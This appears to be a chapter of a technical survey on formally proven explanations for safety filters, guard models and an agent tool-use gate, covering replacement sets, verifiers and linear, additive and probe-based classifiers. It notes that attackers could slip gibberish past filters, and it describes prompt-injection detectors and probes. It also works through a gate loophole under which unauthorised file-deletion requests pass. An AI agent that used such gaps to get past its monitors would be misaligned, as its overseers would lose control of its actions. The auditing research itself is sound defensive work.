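Most neural filters read a sequence of tokens, so their features are positions in the text. The broadest replacement set lets every free position hold any token in the vocabulary. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reports a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens for BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often fine-tune into a classifier. Ten free positions then allow about 7 × 10⁴⁴ texts. A proof for all of them would cover every misspelling, foreign word and string of gibberish that fits in those positions.

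An explanation based on word positions does not cover a text with an extra word. The four-word filter flags "How do I make bread?" with a score of 1. If we treat this text as five positions and let any one of them change, that position could hold "game" and the filter would pass the text. The only sufficient reason is therefore the entire text, including "do", "I" and "bread", which have no effect on the score. But if someone adds "game" at the end, all five original words are still in place and the filter passes the longer text. The proof that the reason is sufficient holds only for five-word texts. If the features are instead the presence and absence of words, the reason is {make, how, no game}, which has fewer conditions and holds for texts of any length.

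An insertion near the beginning causes even more trouble because it shifts every later token. An auditor can cover some changes in length by allowing free positions to be empty and treating the unused positions after the text as free. This adds many free positions and still doesn't cover words inserted between two fixed ones.

Some verification methods can handle changes in a text's length. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes one that proves that a model doesn't become more confident no matter which words are deleted, and another that covers string transformations chosen by the user. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) concerns guarantees for all texts within a given edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. These methods prove that slight edits to a text don't change the verdict. To explain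 a verdict, one would also have to hold some words fixed while the others change.

### Most combinations of words are nonsense

Nearly all of the 7 × 10⁴⁴ texts are gibberish. Developers train filters on ordinary text, so a filter's verdicts on random strings of tokens are hard to predict, and a single string with the other verdict shows that a set of words isn't sufficient. The reason then needs more words just to rule out such strings. An auditor may therefore learn more from a long reason about how the filter handles gibberish than about how it handles requests.

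This is known as the out-of-distribution problem, and it affects many kinds of explanation. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) illustrates it with a classifier that sorts images into zeros and ones. A few pixels may be enough to guarantee the answer "0" among all images of the two digits. They may still not count as a sufficient reason, because filling in the remaining pixels with part of a cat could change the answer to "1".

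Unnatural inputs matter more for a safety filter than for a digit classifier, because attackers can send whatever they like. If a string of gibberish gets a harmful request past the filter, the auditor should know. The auditor therefore needs a broad replacement set to look for such attacks, but a narrower one to explain why the filter flagged an innocent email. The person asking about the email has little use for a reason that must also hold when the left-out words are replaced with gibberish.

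### Stating which inputs are possible

When a gate receives structured requests, an auditor can write down which inputs are possible. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) consider two kinds of constraint. An integrity constraint rules out impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. A dependency constraint is a special case in which some values imply others, as rain implies a wet road.

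The obvious way to use constraints is to search for counterexamples only among inputs that satisfy them. Every reason that is minimal without the constraints then contains one that is minimal with them, so explanations can become shorter.

However, constraints can create misleading reasons. Suppose a gate blocks a request exactly when it carries credentials, and every request to the password manager carries them. "The tool is the password manager" is then a sufficient reason for blocking a request, although the gate's only rule doesn't mention the tool. An auditor could mistake it for a spurious trigger. Cooper and Amgoud call such reasons superfluous and show that there can be exponentially many of them. In the 21-feature version of their example, a classifier outputs the value of its last feature, and a constraint makes that feature equal to 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are.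 When all 21 features are 1, any ten of the first 20 form a minimal reason, which makes 184,756 reasons in addition to the last feature itself.

Cooper and Amgoud solve this by comparing the coverage of reasons, which is the set of possible inputs each reason applies to. They discard a reason if another sufficient reason covers all the same inputs and more. "The request carries credentials" covers every request to the password manager and some others, so it replaces the reason about the tool. In the example with 21 features, only the last feature remains. The drawback is that this takes more computation. Deciding whether a sufficient reason passes this test is complete for Π₂ᴾ, the complementary class to Σ₂ᴾ from the previous section, whereas an ordinary sufficiency check is only coNP-complete.

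Cooper and Amgoud also study a version that takes much less computation because it assumes that the inputs in some dataset are the only possible ones. For a safety filter, the dataset could be a log of real traffic. Finding a minimal reason then takes time proportional to mn² for m logged inputs with n features, and the auditor doesn't need to see inside the filter. But the reason may not hold for inputs outside the dataset. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a classifier that might explain that a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young, and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. These explanations contradict each other for a platypus, which does both. Minimal reasons over all possible inputs never conflict in this way.

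Written constraints work better for rule-based gates than for free text, because nobody can list the rules that separate meaningful English from gibberish. An auditor can still state simple constraints for a text filter, such as requiring the system prompt to stay the same.

### Letting a detector decide what is realistic

Another option is to train a second classifier, π, to detect realistic inputs, with π(x) = 1 if x looks realistic and 0 otherwise. A set of features is sufficient if every input x that has the same values for those features and has π(x) = 1 gets the original verdict. The verifier has to analyze both models at once, and Amir and colleagues prove that this can make explanations much harder to compute.

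Their main result is that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier with the help of a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector. The proof uses the fact that the classifier can be trivial, for example one that recognizes a single input, so that all the difficulty comes from the detector. Detectors tend to be complex, because recognizing every realistic image is harder than telling a zero from a one. The table shows what happens when the detector is a neural network:

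| Task | Without a detector | With a neural detector |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason, decision tree | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason, linear classifier | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Fewest changes that flip the verdict, decision tree | P | NP-complete |
| Fewest changes that flip the verdict, linear classifier | P | NP-complete |

(The results for trees also hold for a slightly more general kind of decision diagram.)

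Even a linear detector makes a linear filter hard to explain. The filter limits one weighted sum of the features, and the detector limits another. Together, these limits can force a sum to equal an exact target, and choosing numbers that add up to an exact target is an NP-complete problem. Decision trees don't have this problem, because a tree filter and a tree detector can be merged into a single tree with little extra computation.

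A guard model is already a neural network, so a neural detector doesn't move these problems into a harder complexity class, but it does give the verifier a second network to analyze. If the detector wrongly rejects a realistic prompt, the proof doesn't cover that prompt, and the explanation won't show that it was left out. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that good detectors are hard to build and treat π as an approximation. An attacker may also write prompts that even a perfect detector would reject as unrealistic, and the proof wouldn't cover those either.

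### One neutral token

The simplest choice is to replace every left-out word with the same neutral token. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports that researchers who evaluate explanations typically delete words or replace them with fixed values. For BERT, the mask token is a natural candidate.

A sufficiency check with the mask token is quick, but it covers only one text. If an auditor keeps "bomb" and masks everything else, the result doesn't show how the filter classifies the text when real words replace the masked ones.

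Masking also breaks the deletion algorithm's assumption that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. A text with all four words of the four-word filter scores 2. If we mask everything except "bomb", the score is 1 and the filter still flags the text. Keeping "game" as well lowers the score to −1, and the text passes. If the algorithm tries to mask the words in the order "how", "make", "game", "bomb", it masks "how" but has to keep "make", because the text would otherwise pass while "game" is still there. It then masks "game", keeps "bomb", and returns {bomb, make}. This set isn't minimal, because "bomb" alone is enough once "game" is masked.

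Bassan and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement affects the length of explanations. They trained BERT models to mark a sufficient reason for each of their own predictions. One model classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and the other judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another. When the mask token replaced the left-out words, the reasons contained on average 29% of a review and 39% of a sentence pair. With random tokens, they contained 50% and 54%. Bassan and colleagues suggest that predictions are harder to preserve with random tokens because these can push the model towards another class. At least 95% of the reasons preserved the prediction in tests with the kind of replacement used in training, but these tests don't prove that the reasons are sufficient.

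A reason that holds under one kind of replacement may fail under another. The same team applied Anchors, a popular tool that looks for words that usually preserve a verdict, to a normally trained BERT. Anchors' reasons for film reviews preserved the prediction in 89% of cases when the other words were replaced with random tokens, but in only 40% when they were replaced with mask tokens. For images of handwritten digits, the figures were 91% with random pixels and 16% with black ones. Even a single neutral value can be a hard test, because a text that consists mostly of mask tokens is itself an unnatural input.

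### Words drawn from a distribution

Filling the gaps with random tokens produces nonsense, so some researchers use a language model to choose words that fit the context. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic.

Pham and colleagues found a problem with this approach while studying a method that scores each word by how much the verdict changes when BERT replaces it. BERT often puts the original word back. It assigns a probability of 98% to "stepping" in a film review with the phrase "a good stepping stone", and more than 99.9% to "hot" in a sentence about hot air balloons. Predictable words therefore get scores near zero even if the classifier depends on them. These scores stayed near zero even when the team randomized part of the classifier's weights, so they depended on BERT, not the classifier.

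The same thing would happen with sufficient reasons, though Pham and colleagues didn't study them. If a harmful word is easy to guess from its context, the language model will usually restore it. The word then looks unnecessary, and the auditor may conclude that the filter would flag the text without it.

Rare words cause the opposite problem. Suppose "game" appears in 1% of texts and "make" in half of them, independently. A text with "bomb" passes the four-word filter only if it contains "game" and not "make", so "bomb" alone preserves the verdict with a probability of 99.5%. This helps the auditor predict how the filter treats ordinary users, but not attackers, who can include "game" every time.

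### Words that are close in meaning

The main study of proven explanations for text, *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021), allows each left-out word to be replaced only by similar words. It uses small neural networks that classify the sentiment of texts. Such a network first converts each word w into a vector x_w, called its embedding, and words that play a similar role tend to have similar vectors. The study defines two regions B(w) around a word.

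- The **ε-ball** contains every vector within a distance ε of the word's own vector: B(w) = {x : ‖x − x_w‖ ≤ ε}.
- The **k-nearest-neighbour box** is the smallest box that contains the vectors of the k words closest to w. Each coordinate may take any value between the lowest and the highest among those k words.

A set of words is a sufficient reason if fixing their vectors guarantees the same verdict, however the other words' vectors vary within their regions. La Malfa and colleagues assign each word a number and look for the sufficient reason with the smallest total. If every word has the same number, this is a sufficient reason with the fewest words.

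Suppose a word and its two neighbours have the vectors (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 1). The box then runs from 1 to 3 in one direction and from 1 to 4 in the other. A proof for the whole box covers all three words, but it must also cover points such as (3, 4) that don't belong to any word. The verifier may find a counterexample at (3, 4), which nobody could type, and the reason would then include a word that it doesn't need.

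With about 15 words in each box and 20 free positions, one of these proofs covers about 3 × 10²³ texts. But all of these texts have the same length as the original, and each free word can only be replaced with one of its neighbours.

The choice of embedding could also cause an explanation of a safety filter to omit important words. La Malfa and colleagues trained their embeddings on the sentiment task, which pulls words associated with the same verdict closer together. If someone did this with a safety filter, the neighbours of "bomb" might be "grenade" and "explosive". The explanation could then leave out "bomb" because the filter still flags the text when any of these neighbours replaces the word. That doesn't mean the filter would still flag the text if "bomb" were replaced by "cake".

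### Why unlimited replacement returns the whole text

La Malfa and colleagues chose limited regions because unlimited ones gave useless explanations. If a left-out word may become any vector, the network has to give the same verdict across an infinite space, most of which is far from any real word. They found this hard and often impossible to guarantee, so in most cases the only sufficient reason is the complete text.

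This can happen even with a limited region. In one of their examples, the review is "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", and the smallest sufficient reason is already the whole review with an ε-ball of radius 0.1. A reader would probably expect "gorgeously" to be enough.

### What La Malfa and colleagues tested

The team used three standard datasets, which contain film reviews (SST), longer film reviews (IMDB) and Twitter posts. They chose 40 texts from each, half positive and half negative, including some that models often get wrong, such as texts with double negations. The inputs were 10 to 100 words long. The classifiers were fully connected and convolutional networks with three to six layers, at most 20,000 parameters and only five numbers per word embedding. Their accuracy ranged from 69% to 89%.

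The team used two verifiers for the sufficiency checks. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks but needed too much memory for convolutional ones, where Neurify was more efficient. To choose which sets to check, the team adapted the hitting-set method from the previous section and a branch-and-bound search for the largest set of words that can be freed. The plain hitting-set method often failed to finish, so they added a step that searches for counterexamples with few changed words. On one short review, the plain method ran out of time after two hours, while the improved version finished in 79 seconds.

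Explanations got longer as the team enlarged the regions. For ε-balls, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the reported length from 5 to 7.5 words and the faster algorithm's time from 8 seconds to 42 minutes. The times varied greatly between texts. The team used boxes for most experiments because k was easier to interpret than ε and verification was faster.

La Malfa and colleagues describe most explanations as short and consistent with the sentiment of the text. Explanations for less accurate networks included seemingly irrelevant words such as "film" and "and". The explanations also helped diagnose errors. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and the explanation indicated that it had treated "not" as a negative word instead of recognizing the double negation. The same method can test whether a verdict depends on words the user wants to exclude,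 such as names.

### High precision without a guarantee

La Malfa and colleagues also checked whether explanations from Anchors were sufficient. Anchors estimates the precision of a set of words, which is the probability that the verdict stays the same when the other words are replaced at random. They used its standard setting, in which a language model generates the replacements. They then tried to prove that the same words were sufficient within boxes of 15 neighbours for fully connected networks and 25 for convolutional ones.

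| Network | Texts | Average precision | Provably sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The boxes were small compared with the range of replacements that Anchors considers, so the team expected high-precision explanations to be fairly robust, but almost none were. Precision is an average, but a single counterexample makes a proof fail, and a verifier is very good at finding rare ones.

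The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, which isn't meant to guarantee that an explanation holds for every replacement. Some of the counterexamples may also be points in a box that don't correspond to any word, so the table doesn't show how many of these explanations would fail on real text. La Malfa and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using their algorithm to add the fewest words needed to make an Anchors explanation provably sufficient.

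These experiments are more than five years old, and the networks were tiny even then. The smaller version of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a very small filter, has over a thousand times as many parameters as the largest of those networks. The results show that proven explanations are possible for short texts and that high precision is a poor substitute for a proof, but not how long the reasons for a modern guard model's verdicts would be.

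### How much real text does a region contain?

Later formal work still uses limited regions. *FAME* (2026), which computes explanations for neural networks, defines an abductive explanation as a set of features that leaves no counterexample within a chosen region around the input. For text, this raises the question of how many real sentences such a region contains.

Casadio and colleagues found that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. They call the mismatch between regions of vectors and the meanings of sentences the embedding gap. In an extreme case, a verifier could succeed on every region without covering a single new sentence. Small ε-balls are easy to verify but contain almost no other text, and enlarging them to include more makes verification harder.

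To improve this trade-off, the team built regions from actual sentences. They took a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and produced variants by introducing typos, deleting or repeating words, or having a language model rephrase it. They converted each variant into a single vector, then drew a box around the vectors and rotated it to fit them more tightly. Since a sentence of any length becomes one vector, such a box can include sentences with added or missing words. These regions were easier to verify than ε-balls and also contained more unseen variants.

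One of their two classifiers recognized medical questions so that a chatbot could avoid giving medical advice, which is close to what a safety filter does. Its dataset had 2,917 questions. The other recognized when a user was asking whether they were talking to a machine. Both were small networks with about 10,000 parameters that read the output of a much larger language model, which makes them similar to activation probes. The proofs cover only the small network, and they concern whether a verdict is stable, not which words led to it. A sentence vector mixes all the words together, so an auditor can't hold one word fixed while freeing the others.

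Even a region built from real sentences can include some with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and it returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If its vector lies in the verified region, the verifier has proved that the classifier will wrongly label it as asking that.

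## Which safety filters can be explained exactly?

A filter that reads a short form instead of free text avoids most of the trouble with replacement sets, because an auditor can list every possible input. Exact reasons are also practical for single decision trees and for filters that add up a separate contribution from each feature. Linear activation probes also work this way, but an exact reason for a probe's verdict lists activations rather than words.

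### Rules for an agent's actions

GlassGate, the research gate that screens AI agents' requests to use tools, has eight blocking rules:

| Rule | Blocks a request when |
|---|---|
| 1 | it carries credentials, the target domain is public or unknown, and the tool sends data out |
| 2 | the tool makes payments and the caller lacks elevated authorization |
| 3 | the declared intent is destructive, the user is not an administrator, and the tool can change or delete data |
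| 4 | the caller has no authorization and asks for write or admin scope |
| 5 | it carries personal data, the declared intent is external sharing, and the domain is not internal |
| 6 | the session has two earlier violations and asks for admin scope |
| 7 | the user is an intern, the declared intent is bulk export, and it carries financial data |
| 8 | the domain is unknown and the request asks for write or admin scope |

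To check whether a set of fields is sufficient, Arunkumar and colleagues run the gate on every possible request that matches the original on those fields. This is feasible because there are only 124,416 possible requests.

In one of their examples, an agent tries to email personal data and credentials to a public website. The caller has no authorization, the user is an analyst, the declared intent is destructive, and the session has two earlier violations. The deletion algorithm checks each of the ten fields once. It keeps the tool, the domain and the credentials flag, and frees the other seven. Five of those seven look suspicious, but none affects the decision, because the request matches only rule 1.

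For a request that passes, three fields can be enough to show that none of the eight rules applies. "Read" scope excludes rules 4, 6 and 8. A declared intent of "routine" excludes rules 3, 5 and 7. A tool that neither sends data out nor makes payments excludes the other two. The file-deletion tool does neither, so GlassGate allows any file-deletion request with "read" scope and "routine" intent, even from a caller with no authorization. An auditor would want to know whether the real system could produce such a request, and who fills in the intent field, since three rules depend on it.

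Brute force stops working once a request has a free-text field or too many combinations of values, and the auditor then needs a SAT solver.

### Should a language model write the audit log?

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether language models can find these reasons. The model receives a request, the gate's decision and the possible values of each field, but not the rules. It has 30 turns, and in each it can either submit an altered request to the gate or query whether a set of fields is sufficient.

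On 120 requests, with reasoning mode off, Claude Haiku 4.5 found a minimal sufficient reason 58% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 50% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 16%. Sonnet failed mostly because it replied in prose instead of the required format, which happened on 55 requests. On the others it was right 92% of the time. Flash-Lite's answers were sufficient 94% of the time, so its usual mistake was to include unnecessary fields.

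The team then added an instruction to remove any field that the decision didn't need. This raised Haiku's score to 75% and Flash-Lite's to 43%. Even so, 17% of Haiku's answers were not sufficient. An audit log containing one of these answers would be wrong, not just wordy, because the fields listed as the reason would not have forced the decision.

A small model can do better with training, but only on policies it has seen. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,000 transcripts of the deletion algorithm. The fine-tuned model found a minimal reason for 92% of 64 GlassGate requests, compared with 81% for Haiku with the extra instruction. On three public policies that were not in its training data, 94% of its answers were sufficient but only 48% were minimal, while Haiku got all 47 of its cases right. The small model made ten checks even on a policy with three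 fields, so it had apparently learned a routine for GlassGate rather than a general method.

All of these models could use a tool that answers sufficiency checks. With the same tool, a few lines of ordinary code find a minimal reason every time. It therefore makes more sense to let the algorithm choose the fields and use a language model, if at all, only to phrase the log entry. If a model chooses the fields, a program can verify its answer with one check for sufficiency and one for each field, or four checks for a three-field reason. Newer models would probably score higher, but their answers would still need checking.

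### Filters that add up weights

A linear filter gives each feature a weight and flags the text if the total is high enough. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, show how to find a smallest sufficient reason for such a filter with little more than a sort:

1. Compute the margin, which is how far the score lies above the threshold.
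2. For each feature, compute the cost of freeing it, which is how much the score falls when the feature takes its worst possible value.
3. Free the cheapest features first, for as long as some margin remains.

For the four-word filter, the text with "bomb", "make" and "how" scores 4 and the threshold is 0, so the margin is 4.

| Feature | Worst value | Cost of freeing it | Margin left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
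| how | absent | 1 | 3 | free |
| make | absent | 2 | 1 | free |
| no game | "game" present | 2 | −1 | keep |
| bomb | absent | 3 | −2 | keep |

The reason is {bomb, no game}. Freeing "make" can shift the score as much as freeing "game", so the algorithm could also have returned {bomb, make}. No reason can be shorter, because freeing even the three features with the smallest effects can shift the score by 5, which is enough to change the decision.

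The method also works for numerical features, as long as each has a lowest and highest possible value. It covers naive Bayes classifiers too, which multiply probabilities, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

To list all the minimal reasons, the algorithm goes through the features from the most to the least influential and tries both keeping and freeing each one. It skips any branch where keeping all the remaining features would not guarantee the decision, so every branch it searches leads to a reason. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested this on naive Bayes classifiers for 37 datasets. Finding one reason took a few tens of microseconds at most, and listing up to a million took no more than 12 seconds. The inputs had about 29,000 minimal reasons each on average, so an auditor can compute far more reasons than anyone could read.

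Real linear filters have many more features. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) describes one that detects prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. Its features are up to 15,000 strings of three to five characters, each counted as present or absent. On 524 test cases, it caught 96% of the attacks and took less than a millisecond per text. The 22-million-parameter version of Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 44%, though Corll had not fine-tuned it for this task. The linear filter also flagged 52% of the harmless documents about security, many of which quote attacks, so an auditor would have good reason to ask which strings were responsible.

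Corll doesn't compute sufficient reasons, but the sorting algorithm would apply directly. However, a reason has to account for absent strings as well as present ones. If thousands of strings have negative weights, the worst case is a text that adds all of them, and the reason may need to include the absence of a great many. An auditor could get shorter reasons by allowing at most, say, 20 new strings. The worst case is then to add the 20 with the most negative weights, which is still simple to calculate.

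The strings also overlap, since a text that contains "bomb" must contain "bom". The algorithm ignores this and considers combinations that no text could have. Its reasons are still sufficient for all real texts, but they may be longer than necessary.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Some filters have a third outcome for borderline cases, which they refer to a person or a slower model. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) extends the method to linear classifiers with this third outcome. When the classifier makes a decision, the sorting algorithm still works, with the margin measured from the edge of the doubtful zone.

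A referral is harder to explain because the score must stay between two thresholds. Suppose the four-word filter flags texts that score 4 or more, passes those that score 0 or less, and refers the rest. "How do I make bread?" scores 1, so the filter refers it. Removing "make" or "how", or adding "game", would lower the score to 0 or less, and adding "bomb" would raise it to 4. The only sufficient reason for the referral therefore includes all four features.

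Sorting no longer works, because freeing a feature may use up little of the margin on one side and a lot on the other. Fernandes and Rocha instead use an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for whether the reason includes each feature. This problem is NP-hard in general but was easy to solve in their tests on ten datasets.

The dataset closest to a text filter was Spambase, which describes each email with 57 numerical features. Explaining a decision took 3 milliseconds, and explaining a referral took 5.5. On average, the smallest reasons contained 28 of the 57 features for a decision and 44 for a referral. Anchors, the sampling-based tool, gave reasons with one or two features for the same emails, but without a guarantee.

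### Trees and sums of small networks

Boosted trees are harder to explain than single decision trees, since their verdict depends on the sum of many trees' scores. PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons*, a documentation page for a Python library, has an example with three trees and four features. When two of the features are fixed, the other two can lead to four combinations of scores:

| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total |
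|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Every total is positive, so the two fixed features are sufficient for a positive verdict, although individual trees sometimes vote against it. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of free features, and this check is coNP-complete.

PyXAI therefore offers "tree-specific" reasons, which are easier to compute. The test for these reasons adds up each tree's worst score, as if all the worst cases could happen together. In the example, that gives −0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.4, so the test rejects the two features even though they are sufficient. A set that passes the test is always sufficient, but it may include features that the verdict doesn't need. An auditor with a small filter can still use a solver to get exact reasons, as in the spam experiment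 with ten words per email.

A neural additive model combines the simple structure of a linear filter with the flexibility of neural networks. It computes

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is a small neural network that reads only one feature. A gate built this way could learn, for instance, that both very small and very large payments are suspicious, which a single weight can't express.

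*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) adapts the sorting method to these models. The method again sorts features by the most that each one's contribution can fall when the feature is freed, but finding a network's lowest output requires a verifier. For each small network, the algorithm narrows the range that contains this lowest output until the features' ranges no longer overlap and it can sort them. It then uses binary search to find the point in the sorted list where the remaining features stop being sufficient. This search takes about log₂ n checks of the whole model, while the deletion algorithm needs n.

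The team tested the method on three tables of medical and financial data, letting the free features vary within a limited distance of their original values. On the breast cancer data, the smallest reasons had 4 features on average and took 36 seconds to find. The deletion algorithm took more than ten minutes and returned reasons with about 16 features. On one financial dataset, the new method was slower than the deletion algorithm, but its reasons were shorter.

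The verifier was necessary even for these simple networks. With tests of 1,000 evenly spaced values of each feature instead, only 31% of the resulting reasons on one financial dataset and 25% on the other were provably sufficient. Evenly spaced samples can miss a narrow dip in a network's output.

### What can an exact reason tell us about an activation probe?

A linear activation probe is a linear filter whose features are the coordinates of a language model's activations, averaged over the tokens. Once the auditor sets a minimum and maximum for each coordinate, the sorting algorithm can therefore find a smallest sufficient reason for the probe's verdict almost instantly. The auditor can take these limits from the values recorded on a large sample of texts, but the proof then covers only activations within those limits.

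These reasons are likely to be very long. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) applied similar arithmetic to a linear probe on an image classifier with 512 coordinates. The reasons averaged 354 coordinates with the paper's best method and 372 with a much faster one. Large language models have thousands of coordinates, and a probe that spreads its weights evenly could need most of them.

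A reason would then consist of thousands of conditions like "coordinate 1,207 is at least 0.31". It guarantees the verdict for every text whose activations satisfy those conditions, but an auditor can't tell from it which texts those are or which words produce such activations.

The probe's score is also a sum over tokens, but each token's share depends on the words before it as well as the word itself, because the activations at that token do. If an auditor frees one word, the shares of all later words can change, so the sorting algorithm no longer applies.

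*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines linear probes that check whether the content an agent has just read contains an injection. The usual tests compare the moment when the injection arrives with other moments in the same attacked conversations. These moments also differ in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read, so a probe can score well by detecting those differences instead of the injection. An auditor would want to find this kind of error, but a list of coordinates could be a correct and minimal reason for the verdict without revealing that the probe had reacted to length, because no coordinate is labelled "length of the last message".

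A verifier would have to analyze both the probe and the language model that computes the activations to prove anything about the words. It would also have to analyze the whole of a guard model, even though the last layer is usually linear too.

### Explaining with prototypes and internal concepts

Some researchers try to make the internal features more meaningful, for example by building a classifier that compares parts of its input with prototypes, which are typical parts of training examples. The classifier adds up the similarities using learned weights, and the prototypes that matched best can serve as the justification for its verdict.

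*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows that these justifications often omit something important. In its example, a network that distinguishes royal penguins from emperor penguins finds a strong match for a royal beak, with a similarity of 8, and answers "royal" by 115 points to 47. The usual explanation would be the royal beak. But another image could match the royal beak equally well and also have similarities of 6 and 7 to an emperor's beak and neck patch. The royal beak would still be the best match, but "emperor" would win by 137 to 115.

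Soria and colleagues instead look for a set of similarities that guarantees the verdict for every image that shares them. They use geometry to limit the unknown similarities. If part of an image is close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from a second one, the part can't be close to the second. The method adds similarities to the explanation until the predicted class wins even in the worst case these limits allow, then removes unnecessary ones. It requires no solver, but it assumes that the last layer is linear.

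Soria and colleagues tested the method on seven image datasets and left other kinds of data to future work. On handwritten digits, the explanations needed only about 6 similarities. On photographs of 200 bird species, they needed 671 on average when the network was right and all 98,000 when it was wrong. Auditors of a safety filter are often most interested in its mistakes, so this would be a serious drawback if it also held for text.

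Hoarau and colleagues keep an ordinary network and treat each coordinate of its second-to-last layer as a concept, though they acknowledge that these coordinates rarely match human ideas like "pointy ears". To make the reason readable, they trace the selected coordinates back to the image and highlight the pixels that influenced them most.

The guarantee covers the coordinates, not the highlighted pixels, so another image with the same highlighted pixels could produce different activations and get a different verdict. The proof also requires a linear last layer and coordinates with fixed limits. Hoarau and colleagues met the second condition by training a network whose coordinates always lie between 0 and 1. Many modern networks have no such limits, and estimating them from samples would weaken the proof to a statistical guarantee. The researchers tested the method on pictures of cats, dogs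 and birds, but have not yet applied it to transformers, the type of network behind most guard models.

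## Do the proofs scale to neural text filters?

The deletion algorithm explains a neural network's verdict by sending its sufficiency checks to a verifier. Much faster verifier-based methods, developed since 2022, can now explain image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but only for small changes to the image. Guard models are much larger and have a structure that is harder to verify. No published work appears to give a proved minimal sufficient reason for a verdict from a guard model of the size that companies deploy.

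### How a verifier answers a sufficiency check

To check sufficiency, the verifier receives a range of values for every input. A kept feature is fixed at its original value, while a freed feature gets a wider range, usually all values within ε of the original. The verifier then tries to prove that the original verdict scores highest for every combination of values in these ranges.

Take a filter with one hidden neuron:

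score = −2 + 3(bomb) + 4(make) − 4 · ReLU(make + game − 1)

The filter flags a text if its score exceeds 0. The neuron responds only when "make" and "game" are both present, and cancels the points for "make". A text with "bomb" and "make" but not "game" scores 5. To check whether "bomb" alone is a sufficient reason, the verifier sets "bomb" to 1 and lets the other two words take any value from 0 to 1. Verifiers usually work with continuous ranges, so the proof also covers meaningless inputs, such as a value of 0.5 for "game". There are three common ways to find the lowest possible score.

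| Method | Reasoning | Lowest score it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4(make) is at least 0 and the neuron's output is at most 1 | 1 + 0 − 4 = −3 |
| Linear relaxation | the neuron's output is at most (make + game)/2 | 1 + 2(make) − 2(game) ≥ −1 |
| Splitting into cases | the neuron outputs either 0 or make + game − 1 | 1 in both cases |

The interval method is too pessimistic because it combines the absence of "make" with the response of a neuron that responds only when "make" is present. Linear relaxation bounds each neuron's output between straight lines, which keeps some of the connection between the neuron and the words, but it still overestimates the output when only one of the two words is present.

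The third method is exact. If make + game is below 1, the neuron outputs 0 and the score is 1 + 4(make). Otherwise the score is 5 − 4(game). Both scores are at least 1, so "bomb" is a sufficient reason, although the two methods that need less computation could not prove it.

Modern exact verifiers combine the last two methods in a procedure called branch and bound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes how it works. The verifier first computes a bound. If the bound doesn't settle the question, the verifier picks a neuron whose sign is uncertain and splits the problem into two cases. It then computes a bound for each case and searches it for a counterexample. The cases multiply quickly, so in practice verifiers stop at a time limit and may return no answer.

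### Why loose bounds make reasons longer

The deletion algorithm treats an inconclusive bound like a timeout and keeps the feature. Suppose it tries to free the three words of the small filter in the order "game", "make", "bomb". With linear relaxation, it frees "game", because the score stays at 1 or more while "make" is fixed. It then fails to prove that "make" can also be freed, so it keeps both "make" and "bomb". The result is {bomb, make}, whereas exact solving gives {bomb}.

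Both sets are sufficient, but only {bomb} is minimal. A loose bound can make the algorithm keep a feature that the verdict doesn't need, but the resulting set is always sufficient.

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, measured how much longer the reasons get without exact solving. Their system, VeriX, runs the deletion algorithm on the pixels of an image and sends each check to the verifier Marabou, with a limit of 300 seconds per check. On a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the reasons contained an average of 181 of 784 pixels with exact solving and 331 with linear relaxation alone. Exact solving took 175 seconds per image, and linear relaxation took 106.

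The difference was small on traffic signs, with 357 pixels against 385. The researchers let free pixels change by up to 5% of the range from black to white in digits, but by only 0.5% in traffic signs. Linear bounds are often tight enough for such small changes.

Linear relaxation also made it feasible to explain larger networks. VeriX used it to explain a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU neurons, which took almost two and a half hours per image.

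### Better orders and fewer checks

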